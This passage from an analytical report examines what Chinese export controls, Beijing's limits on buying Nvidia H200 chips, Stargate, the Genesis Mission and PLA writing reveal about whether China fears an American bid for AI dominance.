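Within weeks, China agreed to suspend the October controls for a year in response to Washington's suspension of the 50% rule, according to Project Blue (2025), a consultancy on critical minerals. The suspension covered six announcements and ran to 10 November 2026, as Xinhua's *China's commerce ministry suspends some export control measures announced on Oct. 9* (2025) reports. Beijing also suspended the ban on selling gallium and germanium to the United States until 27 November 2026. But the law firm Pillsbury says that the ban on supplying the American military remained in force, and China announced no change to the April licences.

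Beijing briefly extended the suspensions when they were due to expire. On 9 November 2026 it extended the pause on the October controls to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. On 24 November it postponed the gallium and germanium ban until 27 January. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA that the timing roughly matched the expiry of the tariff deal, and that the general licensing requirements remained in place.

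The commerce ministry made the November decision a week after threatening countermeasures over Washington's new rule on rented computing. The rule put roughly a quarter of China's AI computing power at risk, and Beijing could have retaliated simply by letting the minerals ban return on 28 November. The ministry chose to protect the trade truce instead, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that access to compute was a matter of national survival.

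A frightened government might still have renewed the suspension to gain time. Cutting off minerals works best the first time, before the other side has built its own refineries, so a government that expected a dangerous American project later might save the ban until then. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) stresses that the short extensions preserved the threat of a ban.

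Beijing suspended the only rule that mentioned AI, but kept its ban on sales to the American military and its April licence requirements for metals used in missiles. This suggests that it is more concerned about American weapons than about American AI laboratories, although the licence requirements also give it leverage over carmakers.

### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia had designed the H20, a weakened AI chip, to comply with the 2023 American export limits. In April 2025 the Commerce Department blocked its sale to China anyway, and Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion. The US government reversed the decision in July. Trump defended the reversal in August by calling the chip "obsolete", while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said the aim was to get Chinese developers addicted to American technology.

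On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained backdoors, hidden features that would let an outsider track or disable it. Nvidia said it did not. Chinese authorities then told AI companies not to buy the chip, citing security, and Nvidia stopped making it without selling any more, according to Brookings, a Washington think tank.

In December 2025 Trump offered China the H200, which is far more powerful than the H20 and useful for training large models, though it is two generations behind Nvidia's best. Under the American rule of January 2026, officials would review each application. Sales to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers, and the chips had to pass through the United States for independent testing and a 25% tariff, as Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* explains.

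Very few of the chips that Washington approved for China arrived. By May 2026 about ten Chinese companies had American permission to buy the H200, but none had received any. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that shipments had begun but were very small, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Licence records that a House committee published in November show that between December and May suppliers asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China and Washington approved 879,868 from Nvidia and its rival AMD. The approved orders described in Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* were all marked "not shipped".

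Beijing allowed in some of the chips. In July 2026 The Information, a technology publication, reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could buy limited quantities for training models. The total might be less than 200,000, and officials wanted companies to use Chinese chips for inference where they could. Several large internet companies later received about 10,000 H200s each. Meanwhile, some 600,000 were sitting in Hong Kong as Beijing withheld approval for large imports, according to two unnamed people quoted in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

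On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the H200 and related chips to China, and gave no reason. It had sold $2.4 billion worth of them to Chinese customers in the previous quarter. If each chip cost about $30,000, that would be about 80,000 chips, which fits the reports of small quotas but would not account for most of the Hong Kong stockpile.

Chinese companies clearly wanted more Nvidia chips. In the unofficial market, a server with eight H200s cost over 6 million yuan (about $900,000) by the end of October, three times the price a year earlier. Alibaba and ByteDance had suggested edits to the conditions Washington planned to put on the sales, according to a congressional summary in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*. The reluctance came from Beijing, which imposed the burden on some of the country's most prominent firms.

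### Would a frightened government turn chips away?

China's refusal of H200s is evidence that Xi does not fear imminent American dominance. If he believed that an American company would build superintelligence within two or three years and that Washington would use it to dominate China, he would have little reason to worry about which chips Chinese companies would depend on in 2035. He would want as many H200s as he could get, and he would probably combine them in one or two enormous clusters instead of letting each company have 10,000.

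China's countermeasures are weaker evidence about whether it fears a slower American bid for dominance than about whether it fears an imminent one. A government that expected the decisive contest in the 2030s might accept weaker models now to build an industry that Washington could not cut off. China had already seen how quickly it could lose access to Nvidia's H20 chip. AI Central, a newsletter, argues that Chinese planners learned from each American reversal that Washington could revoke access again on a political timetable. A state worried only about containment would draw the same lesson.

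Other evidence suggests that China is planning for the long term. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) argues that Chinese AI strategy puts long-term development first. It adds that most of the country's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent, and that its top leaders have not made it a national goal. American Affairs, a policy journal, suggests that the Chinese state has sincerely judged where AI's benefits will come from over the medium and long term, and is not just making the best of a shortage. But Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* quotes a Chinese text that calls for exploring pathways to AGI.

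Confidence in Chinese chips for some tasks is part of the explanation. Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute says in Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* that processors from Huawei and Cambricon can already handle many inference tasks. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms expert quoted in the same article, concedes that the gap between the best Chinese and American models "could persist for quite some time", but he seems untroubled because he thinks China can compete on cheap and practical AI. The quotas fit this limited confidence, since Beijing allowed foreign chips for training, where Chinese ones are weakest.

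The refusal may also have been unrelated to American aims. Gary Marcus's *Has the Chinese government figured out the fact that GPUs ≠ AGI?* lists several possible motives, including protection for companies such as Huawei, black-market supplies and worry about backdoors. It also suggests that Beijing may have realised that piling up chips will not lead to AGI.

Fear of backdoors cannot be the main reason. Beijing let the country's leading AI companies use H200s to train their models, which are among their most valuable secrets. A Chinese university with deep ties to the armed forces also bought H200s in October, according to a Reuters report cited by The Straits Times. If Beijing seriously believed the chips were sabotaged, it would hardly have allowed either.

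Protectionism explains more, because every H200 that Alibaba uses for inference is a sale that Huawei doesn't make, and chipmakers improve partly by filling large orders. But if Beijing were protecting its chipmakers whatever the consequences, it would also have to stop ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent from importing a less powerful Nvidia graphics card, the RTX Pro 5500. The three companies had ordered more than 3 million, with a combined sticker price above $35 billion. If those cards reach their data centres, protectionism and fear of dependence will both look like weaker explanations.

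Bargaining is harder to rule out. Nvidia had lobbied for access to China, and Beijing may have refused the H200 in the hope of getting a better chip or looser controls on chipmaking machines. If that was the plan, it had failed by November 2026, when Washington was tightening its rules and Nvidia had stopped shipping.

The most serious objection to the test is that China had other ways to get American computing power. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that 24% of China's AI computing came from data centres rented abroad and another 22% from smuggled Nvidia chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*. The Chinese government could refuse the chips on offer, please Huawei and still let the country's laboratories train on Nvidia hardware in Malaysia. China lost less by refusing than the 3.4 million figure suggests, so the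 refusal is weaker evidence of calm than it first appears.

### Self-reliance before the controls

Defenders of export controls argue that China's countermeasures are not evidence of anything about American policy, because China wanted its own chips long before 2022. A chip subsidy in 2026 may indeed continue a policy that Beijing would have followed whatever Washington did.

But Chinese planners had years of evidence before the 2022 controls that depending on American technology was dangerous. The Big Fund began a year after Edward Snowden, a contractor for American intelligence, revealed how far American surveillance reached into foreign networks. In 2018 Washington briefly cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from American parts, which nearly put it out of business. Washington restricted sales to Huawei the following year.

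The argument also assumes that China's self-reliance policy hasn't changed. In the policy's early years, Beijing paid for Chinese chip plants but let companies buy whatever foreign chips they liked, and the country imported more than $300 billion worth a year. In 2025, Beijing asked its best AI companies to go without better foreign chips that they could legally buy. The old ambition can explain the subsidies, but not why Beijing became willing to have these companies use worse chips. The American reversals of 2025 are one plausible reason. Another is that Huawei's chips had improved, so companies gave up less by using them than they would have in 2018.

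The changes in China's self-reliance drive after 2022, rather than its existence, are therefore evidence of how Beijing sees American policy. Even those changes mostly show a fear of being cut off, which the containment reading predicts.

### Timing, targets and reversibility

The table compares the measures by what prompted them, whom they hurt and whether Beijing took them back.

| Chinese measure | What came before it | Who bears the cost | Position in early December 2026 |
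|---|---|---|---|
| Micron restrictions, May 2023 | American chip controls | One American company | Never part of the truce |
| Gallium and germanium licences, July 2023 | Dutch controls on chipmaking machines | Buyers everywhere | In force |
| Ban on minerals to the United States, December 2024 | American controls on memory chips and tools | American buyers | Suspended, except for military users |
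| Rare-earth licences, April 2025 | American tariffs | Buyers everywhere | In force |
| Rare-earth rules, October 2025 | American 50% rule | Foreign manufacturers | Suspended |
| Limits on buying the H20 and H200, from July 2025 | American permission to sell | Chinese AI companies | Small quotas allowed |

The mineral measures are poor evidence of what Beijing thinks Washington wants. They came days after foreign restrictions or tariffs and hurt foreigners more than China, and Beijing could suspend two of them in return for concessions. A government would retaliate this way whether it feared American dominance, resented containment or was merely fighting over trade. The speed of the October rules may also be misleading. Officials probably prepared them in advance and waited for an occasion, since a system that complicated would have taken longer than ten days to draft.

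The limits on chip purchases are better evidence because retaliation cannot explain them. Beijing had little to gain from them abroad, apart from a possible bargaining advantage, and it kept them for more than a year while its own companies lobbied for the chips. The limits are most consistent with a leadership that expects a long contest, thinks Washington will use any dependence against it, and does not believe the next two years will decide everything.

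The rule on rented computing will provide a stricter test of whether Beijing fears an imminent American breakthrough once the grace period for existing suppliers ends in February 2027. One Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, may already have to delay its next model, and Moonshot has abandoned a $150 million lease in Indonesia. If Beijing was relaxed about the H200 only because Chinese companies could rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia, it should now want the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, provided Nvidia will still deliver them. If it leaves them there after Chinese companies lose access to rented chips, the case that it fears such a breakthrough will be much weaker.

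## Stargate, the AI Action Plan and the Genesis Mission

A Chinese analyst looking for the project that might give the United States a decisive lead in AI would start with Stargate, the AI Action Plan and the Genesis Mission, all announced in 2025. American officials have described them in terms of races, dominance and the Manhattan Project, but the budgets and legal texts are much more modest. Chinese analysts disagree about whether to give more weight to the officials' language or to the budgets and legal texts.

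### Where the programmes stand in late 2026

President Trump announced Stargate at the White House in January 2025, the day after he took office. OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank and the American software company Oracle planned to spend up to $500 billion on data centres over four years. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus* puts the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, at about 820 megawatts. Another site is under construction in New Mexico, where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that the site will have the computing power of 5.1 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2028. An H100 calculates about as fast as an H200, so the site would have more than eight times the computing power of the H200s stranded in Hong Kong.

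Plans are expanding faster than construction. In August 2026 OpenAI leased a ten-gigawatt campus, roughly twelve times the size of Abilene, from a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). A month earlier, ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026) relayed an American trade publication's warning that the organisers still had to prove they could turn the idea into working infrastructure.

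The AI Action Plan came out in July 2025, three days before China published its own plan for global AI governance. It covers innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. Axios (2025) reported that the core of the plan was permission for the industry to move as fast as it wanted. The plan is not a law, but Trump has carried out parts of it by executive order. On the day of its release he told agencies to speed up permits for data centres and to promote exports of complete American AI packages. Cai Cuihong and Wang Yibo (2026) of Fudan University recount in *From Technology to Power* that in April 2026 he used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for steering industry towards defence needs, to support the power supply that AI requires.

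Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The Department of Energy is connecting its national laboratories' supercomputers and the government's scientific data on one platform. Researchers will use it to train AI models and to build agents, programs that can suggest hypotheses and run experiments with little supervision. The goal is to double the productivity of American science within a decade. By October 2026, the first year's awards had gone to 297 projects, according to *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

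The Genesis Mission is short of money. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that about 15 agencies have committed more than $5 billion and companies another $2.5 billion, partly in computing time and access to models. But Darío Gil, who runs the mission, told FedScoop that it was "limited by funding". The White House had asked Congress for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and both chambers refused. A Senate draft would give Genesis about $468 million for the 2027 financial year.

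### The language of dominance

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has the slogan "Winning the Race" on its cover and opens with a quotation from Trump calling it a national security imperative to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The government's website for the plan, *AI Action Plan*, also describes a race for global dominance in AI. Trump repeated the theme in his order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), published in the Federal Register, which calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project".

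Taken literally, a lead that nobody can challenge is very close to what a bid for dominance would aim for. These texts are also authoritative by the standards American specialists apply to Chinese ones, since the president signed one and another includes his words.

But Trump uses "dominance" loosely. He also promises "energy dominance" in the Genesis order, and no government takes that as a threat to disarm it. According to the AI website, whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards and reap economic and security benefits, which describes a market leader more than a conqueror. Cai and Wang seem to have got used to the word, since they leave it out of the Chinese name of Trump's National Energy Dominance Council.

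The comparison with the Manhattan Project is harder to explain away. That project produced the atomic bomb and gave the United States a nuclear monopoly for four years. In the White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025), the administration preferred a comparison with the Apollo programme, which beat the Soviet Union to the Moon without endangering it. But a Chinese reader might remember that in November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI.

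Of all these texts, the commission's recommendation came closest to proposing a bid for dominance, because the product would be AGI and the commission exists to study the rivalry with China. It was only advice, and Genesis does not carry it out. Some Americans also criticized it. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, called such a narrow model a strategic mistake and preferred Apollo, which they saw as an effort by the whole of society. Yet they considered American leadership in AGI vital to national security, so their objection would do little to reassure a worried Chinese reader.

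On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", which made American vocabulary even harder to interpret. The order explains the title of November's export rule. According to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, the aim was to improve the image of an unpopular technology. In one poll, 73% of respondents said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. The Department of Energy's Genesis website now refers to a "global SI race".

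Now that Washington calls AI "super intelligence," neither side can rely on the term as a warning sign. American officials would use the same words to announce a real superintelligence project and a grant for battery research, and a Chinese official who attacks American "super intelligence" may only mean American AI in general.

### A Manhattan Project without the money

Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025) point out in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* that an executive order cannot create new funding or legal powers. Trump's order gives one department specific tasks, mostly inventories, plans and a demonstration with equipment it already has. *The Genesis Mission*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, expected the organisers to redeploy existing resources, leaving some research programmes worse off. A year later, Gil disputed reports that his office had diverted research funds to Genesis, according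 to Clare Zhang's (2026) *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

Before the order, Congress had given the Energy Department $150 million in the tax law of July 2025 for "transformational artificial intelligence models", including "self-improving" ones that might help design chips. The word "self-improving" should interest a Chinese analyst more than the Manhattan comparison does, because many theorists expect superintelligence to come from AI that improves itself. But the sum is only about 0.03% of what Stargate's backers plan to spend.

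Seven of the 26 challenges on the department's first list for Genesis concern nuclear weapons and national security, according to Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*. Three are protective: detecting a nuclear or radiological attack, tracing radioactive material to its source, and spotting signs that such material is going where it shouldn't. The other four serve the American arsenal. AI would search old records of weapons tests, help run experiments on how weapons behave, assist with safety planning at production sites, and speed up the handover from weapons designers to builders.

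None of these projects would by itself let the United States disarm China, and Herbert Lin of Stanford told the magazine that nobody was proposing to let AI launch nuclear weapons. The challenge most relevant to a dominance reading is one of the protective ones, because software that searches satellite images for stray nuclear material might, with different training, search for mobile missile launchers. Finding those launchers is one way Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a state with superintelligence escaping retaliation.

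Some Chinese scholars worried about AI and nuclear weapons before the Genesis Mission existed. Ding and Jiang (2025), writing in a Shanghai journal, argued that Washington was letting AI spread from conventional to nuclear arms to preserve its hegemony. They thought this spread could encourage a pre-emptive nuclear strike.

### A mobilised nation or a paying customer

Xin, Yao and colleagues (2026), at Fudan University's centre for AI governance, accepted the Manhattan comparison in *National Mobilization for the AI Era*. Judging Genesis by its "policy intensity and organizational scale", they concluded that it was a nationwide mobilisation on the scale of Apollo and the Manhattan Project. They expected it to turn federal data into a "strategic force", make American research more efficient and reshape technological competition.

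"Mobilisation" may sound more threatening in English than it does to a Chinese academic. In April 2025 Xi told a Politburo study session that China should develop AI using its "new whole-nation system", meaning the state's ability to concentrate money and talent on one goal. The Fudan researchers are therefore describing a rival that has adopted a method Xi has endorsed for China. Their forecast of better science and tougher competition fits the competitiveness reading.

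Zhang Zhipeng (2025), in *Likening Trump's AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken*, reached the opposite conclusion in the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper. He writes that the federal government seized the land, hired the scientists, set the agenda and controlled the patents in the 1940s, but that with Genesis it has become a "mere tenant", buying technology services it does not own, control or even understand. He notes that the phrase "subject to available appropriations" appears six times in the order, and calls the mission an unfunded mandate.

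The count is correct, and his warning about money has held up fairly well. His argument about tenancy is weaker. Zhang quotes the order as telling the Energy Department to "identify … resources available through industry partners", but he leaves out the words that put the government's own computers first. Washington also owns the national laboratories and, according to the order, the world's largest collection of scientific datasets. He treats the rules on intellectual property as a sign of dependence, but they cover inventions made under the mission.

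Zhang's description fits Stargate much better, since companies put up the money and own the chips. Cai and Wang acknowledge that Stargate is mainly a corporate project, but they say it deeply binds the interests of companies and the government. In their account, companies provide $500 billion, and the government provides easier permits, energy, diplomatic support and political protection. They also say the two sides invest jointly and share the risks and profits, but that does not follow from this description, in which all the money is private.

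Cai and Wang see Stargate as part of a larger change. They argue that earlier presidents treated AI as a technology, while Trump treats it as a form of national power and a way to display his own. They think Washington now wants a technical lead and also wants other countries to adopt American chips, models and standards that would be hard to replace later. Cai and Wang call this hegemony, but it depends on customers, and China can resist it by offering an alternative. They recommend self-reliance and closer technological cooperation with developing countries. They also call Genesis a national mobilisation, citing the Fudan centre's report. Wang co-wrote that report, so the two texts offer roughly one opinion on Genesis.

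Lu Chuanying and Cai Yue of Tongji University in Shanghai use the strongest language. In *Trump Administration 2.0 and the New Stage of China-US AI Competition* (2025), they argue that Washington has moved from seeking a relative advantage to seeking absolute dominance, and now wants to lock in the gap rather than just stay ahead. They name Stargate in their summary of Trump's priorities. A gap that China could never close would be most of what a state bidding for dominance wants. But they also describe China as catching up despite the restrictions, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that American power will soon be irresistible. They attribute the new goal largely to American anxiety about Chinese progress, the kind of fear that drives conflict in Jervis's spiral model.

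Lu and Cai also think American rhetoric goes further than policy, because the White House kept some rules on managing risk in its instructions to agencies on using AI. Their article is not always reliable. For example, they credit Trump with tightening procurement rules in February 2024, when Biden was president.

The Chinese press has portrayed American policy as hostile, but in terms that fit the containment reading. After a Republican congressman called China the "supervillain" of global AI in July 2026, *Who Is Real 'Supervillain' in Global AI?* (2026), in the science ministry's newspaper Science and Technology Daily, replied that some American politicians had politicised the technology. The introduction to Guancha.cn's interview with Cai Cuihong, *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), describes a long campaign to hem in China's high-technology industries and says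 that alarm in Washington is now close to panic.

### A state project, a corporate boom or a bubble

The Fudan and Tongji scholars mostly see a state strategy that companies help carry out, while Zhang sees a weak state that depends on companies. Some Chinese writers doubt that the investment will pay off. Lu and Cai wrote in 2025 that the return on such huge spending was uncertain because AI still had limited uses in medicine, manufacturing and education.

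When Trump renamed AI "Super Intelligence", the Chinese policy scholar Jiang Yuhao saw the term as a new label for a disappointing product. According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), he argued that AI spending had raised productivity among data-centre operators and software developers but not in the rest of the economy. He also thought that current models could handle only knowledge that people can write down.

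Each view would justify a different Chinese policy. If Stargate is a state project, Beijing has more reason to treat its largest data centres as strategic targets. But Beijing could also negotiate with Washington, because Washington can promise to limit a project it controls.

If Stargate is a corporate boom, the hope of profit explains its size without any bid for dominance. But a company could build superintelligence while pursuing revenue, and the government could then buy the model or take it over. Until then, Washington would struggle to make credible promises about a project it did not run. If Zhang is right, a deliberate American bid is less likely, but an accidental one is harder to prevent by agreement.

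Cai and Wang describe a dispute that shows how mixed the evidence is. In March 2026 Anthropic objected to the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded by naming the company a supply-chain risk and barring defence contractors from using its technology on related projects. Anthropic was able to refuse, which fits the corporate view, but the government penalised it for refusing.

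If the boom is a bubble, Beijing can wait, since there is no point in sabotaging a project that is about to run out of money. But anyone who believes this risks missing a real danger. Slow productivity growth in hotels and hospitals is weak evidence of whether AI can break into computer networks, and Cai and Wang credit Anthropic's Mythos model with abilities that may exceed those of professional hackers. The data centres would also survive a crash, and the government or a surviving company could buy the compute cheaply, much as investors bought bankrupt railways and fibre-optic networks after earlier booms.

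The energy company Envision is building an 800-megawatt data centre campus in Inner Mongolia for two internet companies. Tom's Hardware reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis put the cost of the first stage at a fifth of that of comparable American projects. The campus has a commercial purpose and will be nearly as big as Abilene, so Chinese officials can see at home that size alone cannot prove a strategic motive. The later Stargate sites are much larger, though, and will probably have better chips.

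A collapse in AI investment would be a better test. If Washington let unprofitable data centres close or change hands, Stargate would look like a business. If Washington paid companies to keep building more compute than customers wanted, Beijing could ask what Chamberlain asked about German arms in 1939. A rescue could still have an ordinary motive, such as protecting banks and pension funds. Beijing would learn more from what Washington demanded in return, especially if that included control of the compute.

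## Chinese military writing on American military AI

Observers in Beijing can't easily tell what a data centre in Texas is for, but a Pentagon drone programme is plainly military. Even so, a military AI programme fits all three readings of the American buildup. Officers and engineers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, have followed American work on military AI since the 1980s. In the articles that foreign researchers have collected, these PLA writers mostly treat the United States as the military to catch up with.

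### Programmes aimed openly at China

The Pentagon announced Replicator in August 2023, promising to field thousands of autonomous drones and boats within two years, all cheap enough to lose in battle. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, said they would help overcome China's biggest advantage, its larger numbers of ships, missiles and people. By the deadline the armed forces had reportedly received only hundreds.

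Replicator looks defensive, since small drones are better at stopping an invasion fleet than at conquering a country as populous as China. But American planners have in mind a Chinese fleet bound for Taiwan. Beijing claims the island, so it would object to Replicator even if it were certain that Washington wanted only to protect Taiwan.

The Pentagon is also linking the sensors and weapons of all its services, an effort called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control. It aims to speed up the kill chain, the steps from spotting a target to striking it and checking the result. For example, a satellite might find a ship, software might identify it, and a commander might choose the nearest weapon, whichever service owned it.

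In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy that relies heavily on commercial AI. It called for the newest models to reach the armed forces within 30 days of public release and required suppliers to permit any lawful use, a demand at the centre of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. By September up to 2 million people a week were using the department's AI platform, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, spoke of "maintaining U.S. dominance" in AI and said the department wanted to use the commercial dominance of American laboratories. A Chinese analyst who doubted that Stargate had any military purpose would have to consider that remark.

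### The United States as rival and model

*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a Lancaster University study, examines how American programmes shape Chinese thinking. The researchers searched China's largest academic database for every article with both "intelligent" and "military" in the title. They found 140, published between 1988 and 2022 and written mainly by officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics. They read all of them, more than 800,000 Chinese characters, and used software to count words and find which ones appeared next to "USA".

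The United States appeared in 90 of the 140 articles and was named more often than all other countries combined. The earliest article, from 1988, described American software for military decisions and called for China to show "some sense of urgency". Few others followed until 2015. Interest then grew quickly after the Pentagon announced its Third Offset strategy, a plan to use AI and other new technology to preserve its advantage over China and Russia, and after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat a champion at the board game Go.

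Chinese authors saw these events as a warning about China's weakness. Wang Li, of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, wrote in 2017 that the Third Offset was meant to widen the gap with potential opponents. "Being backward means being under the control of others," he added. Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defence University argued in 2016 that an army could replace old equipment and, given time, catch up on information technology. But he thought an army that fell behind in AI might never recover, because it might not have time to catch up during a war.

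Hu's argument implies that a lead in military AI could become permanent, which is close to the reasoning of those who see the American buildup as a bid for dominance. But he used it to criticise China for moving slowly, and it would apply to any rival that got ahead.

The Lancaster researchers also found a good deal of admiration among Chinese strategists, who borrowed American concepts and terms. China's national AI plan of July 2017 came out less than a year after two White House reports on AI, and some foreign analysts noted that it closely resembled them. Officers who copy a rival's programmes probably see them as normal for a competent army, which fits the competitiveness reading.

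These findings need some caution. A search for "military" in the title would miss an article called "AI and nuclear deterrence", so the sample can't show how common nuclear fears are. The researchers acknowledge that people who write about military AI tend to be enthusiasts for it. They counted words but did not sort the articles by attitude, so a dry list of American projects adds as much to the count as a warning about them, and the evidence for anxiety and admiration consists of passages they chose to quote. The sample also ends in 2022, before Replicator and before the Pentagon had bought large language models in any quantity.

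*China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University centre that studies technology and security, draws on 59 journal articles by Chinese defence experts from 2020 to 2022. Sam Bresnick, one of the CSET researchers who read the articles, told the Lawfare podcast that these experts worried that China was still behind and that the gap might be widening, but hoped to use AI to leapfrog the United States in the longer run. This agrees with the Lancaster findings, though the two samples overlap in years and may share some articles.

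More recent articles deal mostly with the PLA's own problems. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-linked journals and newspapers, published between January 2024 and July 2025. Their main subject was how to build AI into Chinese kill chains and logistics. *PLA Daily* alone ran one or two articles a month on kill chains. PLA-linked writers complained of too little battlefield data and of commanders who did not understand AI.

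The American threats these authors described were usually practical. Scholars at the National University of Defense Technology warned that an unnamed "hegemonic country" with autonomous weapons would intervene abroad more readily. Others feared hidden backdoors in AI systems. Two professors at the PLA's Army Engineering University worried that an enemy might attack the computing centres and power plants on which military AI depends. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that rivals will threaten the same kind of facilities to stop a bid for dominance, but the two professors were concerned with protecting China's.

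Wang and colleagues found little discussion of escalation, political instability or AI escaping human control. They work at a RAND centre that studies the geopolitics of AGI, so they are unlikely to have overlooked such passages. Their finding is modest evidence that PLA authors were not preoccupied with an American superweapon. It is not stronger evidence because engineers who write about sensors have little reason to discuss grand strategy, and officers who do discuss it may publish only in restricted journals.

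### "Absolute military advantage"

Chinese officials, unlike the engineers, discuss American aims. China's 2019 defence white paper said that the United States was pursuing "absolute military superiority". The CHIPS Act and the October export controls came in 2022, so the recent AI buildup cannot have caused Beijing's belief that Washington wants overwhelming military strength.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in its *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), asked all countries, especially major ones, to "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage" through AI and never to use military AI to start a war or pursue hegemony. The paper named no country. In November 2023, defence ministry spokesman Wu Qian repeated a related line from the paper, that China opposes using an advantage in AI to undermine other countries' sovereignty,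 according to Jiang (2023), in *China's Defense Ministry calls for 'prudent and responsible' approach to AI*. In April 2025, the foreign ministry again asked countries not to seek absolute military advantage.

*China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, published by China's State Council Information Office in November 2025, says that "a certain country seeks absolute strategic superiority". The country is obviously the United States, since the paper goes on to blame it for leaving two missile treaties with Moscow. As a government white paper, the text is fully authoritative. The absolute superiority it describes is close to a lead that rivals could no longer resist.

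But as evidence that Washington was seeking absolute superiority, the paper cited American armaments, combat readiness and alliances. Its next paragraph described AI, along with space and cyberspace, as a field in which military uses were developing fast, and did not attribute this to any one country. A reader has to combine the two paragraphs to get the claim that Washington was seeking superiority through AI.

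The defence ministry came closer to joining them on 11 March 2026. Dawn's *China warns US AI military use can create 'Terminator' world* (2026) recounts that the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic a few days earlier and cleared Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, for classified work. A reporter asked about these decisions and the American use of AI in operations against Venezuela and Iran. Spokesman Jiang Bin warned that giving algorithms power over life and death could lead to the disaster in the film *The Terminator*, in which machines fight humans. According to the Chinese text on Tencent News, he also said that China opposed using an advantage in AI to seek "absolute military hegemony".

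On 24 September a reporter asked Jiang nearly the same question, about American media reports that the US military was using AI widely in its operations. According to Sina Finance, this time he said only that AI should serve people, that humans should control weapons and that international rules should apply. He did not mention hegemony, *The Terminator* or the United States. Xi had been due to arrive in America the day before for a summit.

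The Pentagon's interest in AI had not declined during those six months, so the difference between the two answers probably reflects diplomacy. The ministry was still courteous towards Washington on 13 November, after the two militaries had held talks on preventing crises. Xinhua reported that it spoke of a shared interest in stable relations. In the same briefing, it accused Japan of betraying its promises of peace and edging towards nuclear weapons. The ministry was clearly still willing to criticise other governments harshly, so its statements about American AI are a poor guide to how much it fears the technology.

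### Fears for the nuclear deterrent

A more specific fear is that AI could help the United States destroy China's nuclear weapons before China could use them. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, so its deterrent depends on having enough missiles left after an attack. It hides some on trucks and submarines, but AI could make these easier to find, and missile defences could then stop the few missiles that survived.

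The two dangers, losing missiles before launch and having the rest intercepted, compound each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China has 100 missiles on trucks, the United States can find and destroy half of them, and American defences stop 80% of the rest. Then 50 missiles survive and 10 get through. If AI raises the share destroyed to 90%, only 10 survive and 2 get through, even with the same missile defences. A Chinese planner could therefore worry about AI far short of superintelligence.

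This fear has some official support. In the white paper, China's State Council Information Office wrote that missile defence and the military uses of space, cyberspace and AI were together "reshaping the traditional strategic offense-defense dynamic". This is close to Jervis's language for a worsening security dilemma. The office was much more specific about Golden Dome, a planned American missile shield, and urged Washington to stop developing global missile defences. Ding and Jiang express a similar concern when they warn about AI in nuclear arms.

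Some of China's actions also fit this fear. The Pentagon's estimate of China's nuclear warheads rose from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024, and in 2021 researchers found about 300 new missile silos in satellite photographs. The white paper mentions work on early warning, getting missiles past defences and helping nuclear forces survive an attack. A state that expected an enemy to find its hidden missiles might well build more silos than that enemy could hit.

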